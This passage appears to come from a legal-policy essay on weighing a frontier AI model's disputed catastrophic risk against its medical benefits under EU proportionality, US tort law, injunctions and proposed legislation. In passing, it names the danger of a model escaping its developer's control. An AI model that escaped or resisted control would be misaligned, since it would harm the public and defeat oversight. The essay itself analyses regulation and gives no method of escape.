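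Anthropic's August report also has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company, according to the table of contents reproduced in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). Such benefits come from everything the company does. To oppose a delay to one model, Anthropic would need evidence of what the public would lose during the delay.

### A disputed chance of a million deaths

Suppose a regulator wants to delay a new model for six months of extra testing. Its experts think there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the model will help cause a million deaths, or 100 expected deaths. The company puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, or 0.1 expected deaths. It also says the model will speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives a year, so the delay would result in 1,000 more deaths.

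The experts may disagree less than they seem to, because the company's figure assumes that its safety case is sound. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that the safety case is seriously flawed, and a 1-in-100 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. Johnson proposed this kind of reasoning for the collider, and it has the same weakness here, because the chance of disaster if the safety case is flawed is a guess. In its October review, METR found the argument inadequate but still thought the conclusion was probably right, so finding a flaw in a safety case does not establish how likely disaster is.

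The delay looks indefensible on the company's medical figures, even if the regulator is right about the danger. But some of the medical benefit might not be lost, because researchers could use older models or a competitor's, and the company could give the new model to selected hospitals and laboratories. The table is based on the assumption that testing would halve the danger.

| Share of medical benefit lost | Lives lost through delay | Deaths avoided, regulator's estimate | Deaths avoided, company's estimate |
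|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 5 percent | 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 50 | 0.05 |

On the regulator's estimate, the delay is justified if less than 5 percent of the benefit depends on immediate general release. On the company's estimate, almost any loss of medical benefit would make the delay unjustified. The share of the benefit lost is easier to investigate than the chance of disaster, because doctors and drug researchers could testify about what they can do with existing models.

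**Proportionality.** In the EU, the company would challenge the Commission's restriction. Protecting life is plainly a legitimate aim, but whether a delay advances it depends on the danger. If the danger is that terrorists will misuse the model, keeping it from the general public helps, though limited access for hospitals might protect the public equally well while giving up less. If the danger is that the model will escape control, delaying its release may achieve little, because the company is already running it internally.

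The test gives no clear answer at the balancing step. Alexy's formula would grade both the danger and the loss to patients as serious (4). If the evidence for each is only plausible (½), the result is 1, a stalemate. The scale has no grade above serious, so a million deaths get the same grade as fifty. The formula also has no separate term for probability. Its reliability grade measures how good the evidence is, and there can be very good evidence that a chance is small. A judge would have to allow for the small chance when grading seriousness, and the formula doesn't specify how. The outcome would probably depend on how far the court defers to the regulator. The EU court upheld the ban on Pfizer's antibiotic because the Council had scientific reasons for it, but a regulator that had only a suspicion would lose.

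**Risk-utility.** Under American product liability law, a court can consider whether six more months of testing would have been worth the cost, which is the right question. At an assumed $10 million a life, avoiding 50 expected deaths is worth $500 million, so the company should have done the testing if it would have cost less than that. In New York, the court would also count the value to patients, under the factor for usefulness to the public. California's *Barker* factors focus on the product and the consumer, and might leave out future patients.

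Nobody can bring the claim until the model has injured someone, and by then the damage could far exceed what the company can pay. A million deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $10 trillion. A company worth $500 billion can lose only $500 billion. If such a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to spend no more than $50 million on preventing it, though its expected cost is $1 billion.

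**Injunctions.** A private plaintiff who asked an American court to stop the release would fail because *Winter* requires likely harm. The judge would never get to the public interest, the factor that includes medical benefits. SB 53 provides for penalties but does not let the attorney general delay a model, and New York's law follows it closely.

The regulator would do better under the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the regulator could argue that the risk exists today even though the disaster is unlikely. The company would reply that a 1-in-10,000 chance is not "material". The bill leaves this open, and under *Loper Bright* judges would have to decide what the word means. They could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Once the order stood, the government could enforce it by injunction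 without showing irreparable harm. A six-month delay would need at least one renewal.

The company's best argument would be that ignoring 1,000 patients is arbitrary. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted unreasonably by disregarding costs when Congress had told it to regulate if "appropriate". But in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court held that the EPA could not consider costs in setting air quality standards, because that part of the statute did not provide for it. *Whitman* looks closer, because Congress would have included benefits in the auditors' benchmark but not in the emergency power, which suggests that it left them out deliberately.

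### Charging for disasters before they happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, addresses the limit on what a company can pay. He argues for punitive damages that reflect uninsurable risk, meaning the risk of harm too large for any company or insurer to cover. Courts would add them in smaller cases, where a model had injured someone through a failure that could have led to a catastrophe.

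In the hypothetical, the expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. Suppose the same kind of failure is expected to cause 20 smaller injuries, with compensation of $2 million each. If each case also carried $50 million in punitive damages, the company would face the full $1 billion and have a reason to spend up to that much on safety. Because the plaintiffs would have real injuries, they could sue without having to show that a catastrophe was likely.

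The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be valid, and here they are 25 times as large. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. But Weil's damages are for exposing people to a risk, and the Court did allow juries to consider risk to others in judging how blameworthy the conduct was, so this objection is weaker than the first. Most states also require malice or something close to it for punitive damages. A legislature could drop that requirement, as Weil proposes, but it could not lift the constitutional limits.

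Punitive damages would also depend on the disputed probability of disaster. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the punitive damages in each case fall from $50 million to $50,000. Jurors would have to choose between these figures using much the same expert evidence that leaves the other tests unresolved, although they would also have an actual failure to study. A disaster may also come without smaller injuries beforehand. For example, a model that helps terrorists make a virus might hurt nobody until the virus spreads.

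Weil also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the older version of the rule, a judge considers whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its dangers, so a developer could again cite its medical benefits. The newer version leaves that factor out.

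Critics who emphasise innovation object that developers would pay for harm to strangers but receive little of the value of benefits to strangers. If a model leads to a cheap cure, for example, most of the value goes to patients. A company that pays the full expected cost of a disaster but collects only a tenth of the medical benefit might cancel a model that the public would be better off having. Supporters can answer that governments may pay for the benefits directly, through research grants or prizes, and that forgiving harm rewards dangerous companies as much as useful ones. This answer is good in principle, but it depends on a legislature creating the payments.

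Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, hoping insurers would insist on safer practices. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance against cyberattacks, doubt they would, because such insurance has done little to improve companies' security. Nuclear power is another reason for doubt, because when insurers would not cover a major reactor accident, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited operators' liability so that the industry could grow and benefit the whole country.

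The FRONTIER Act preserves general state law, so it would leave Weil's approach available against developers. It would give licensed auditors more protection, because plaintiffs could sue them over a catastrophe only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.
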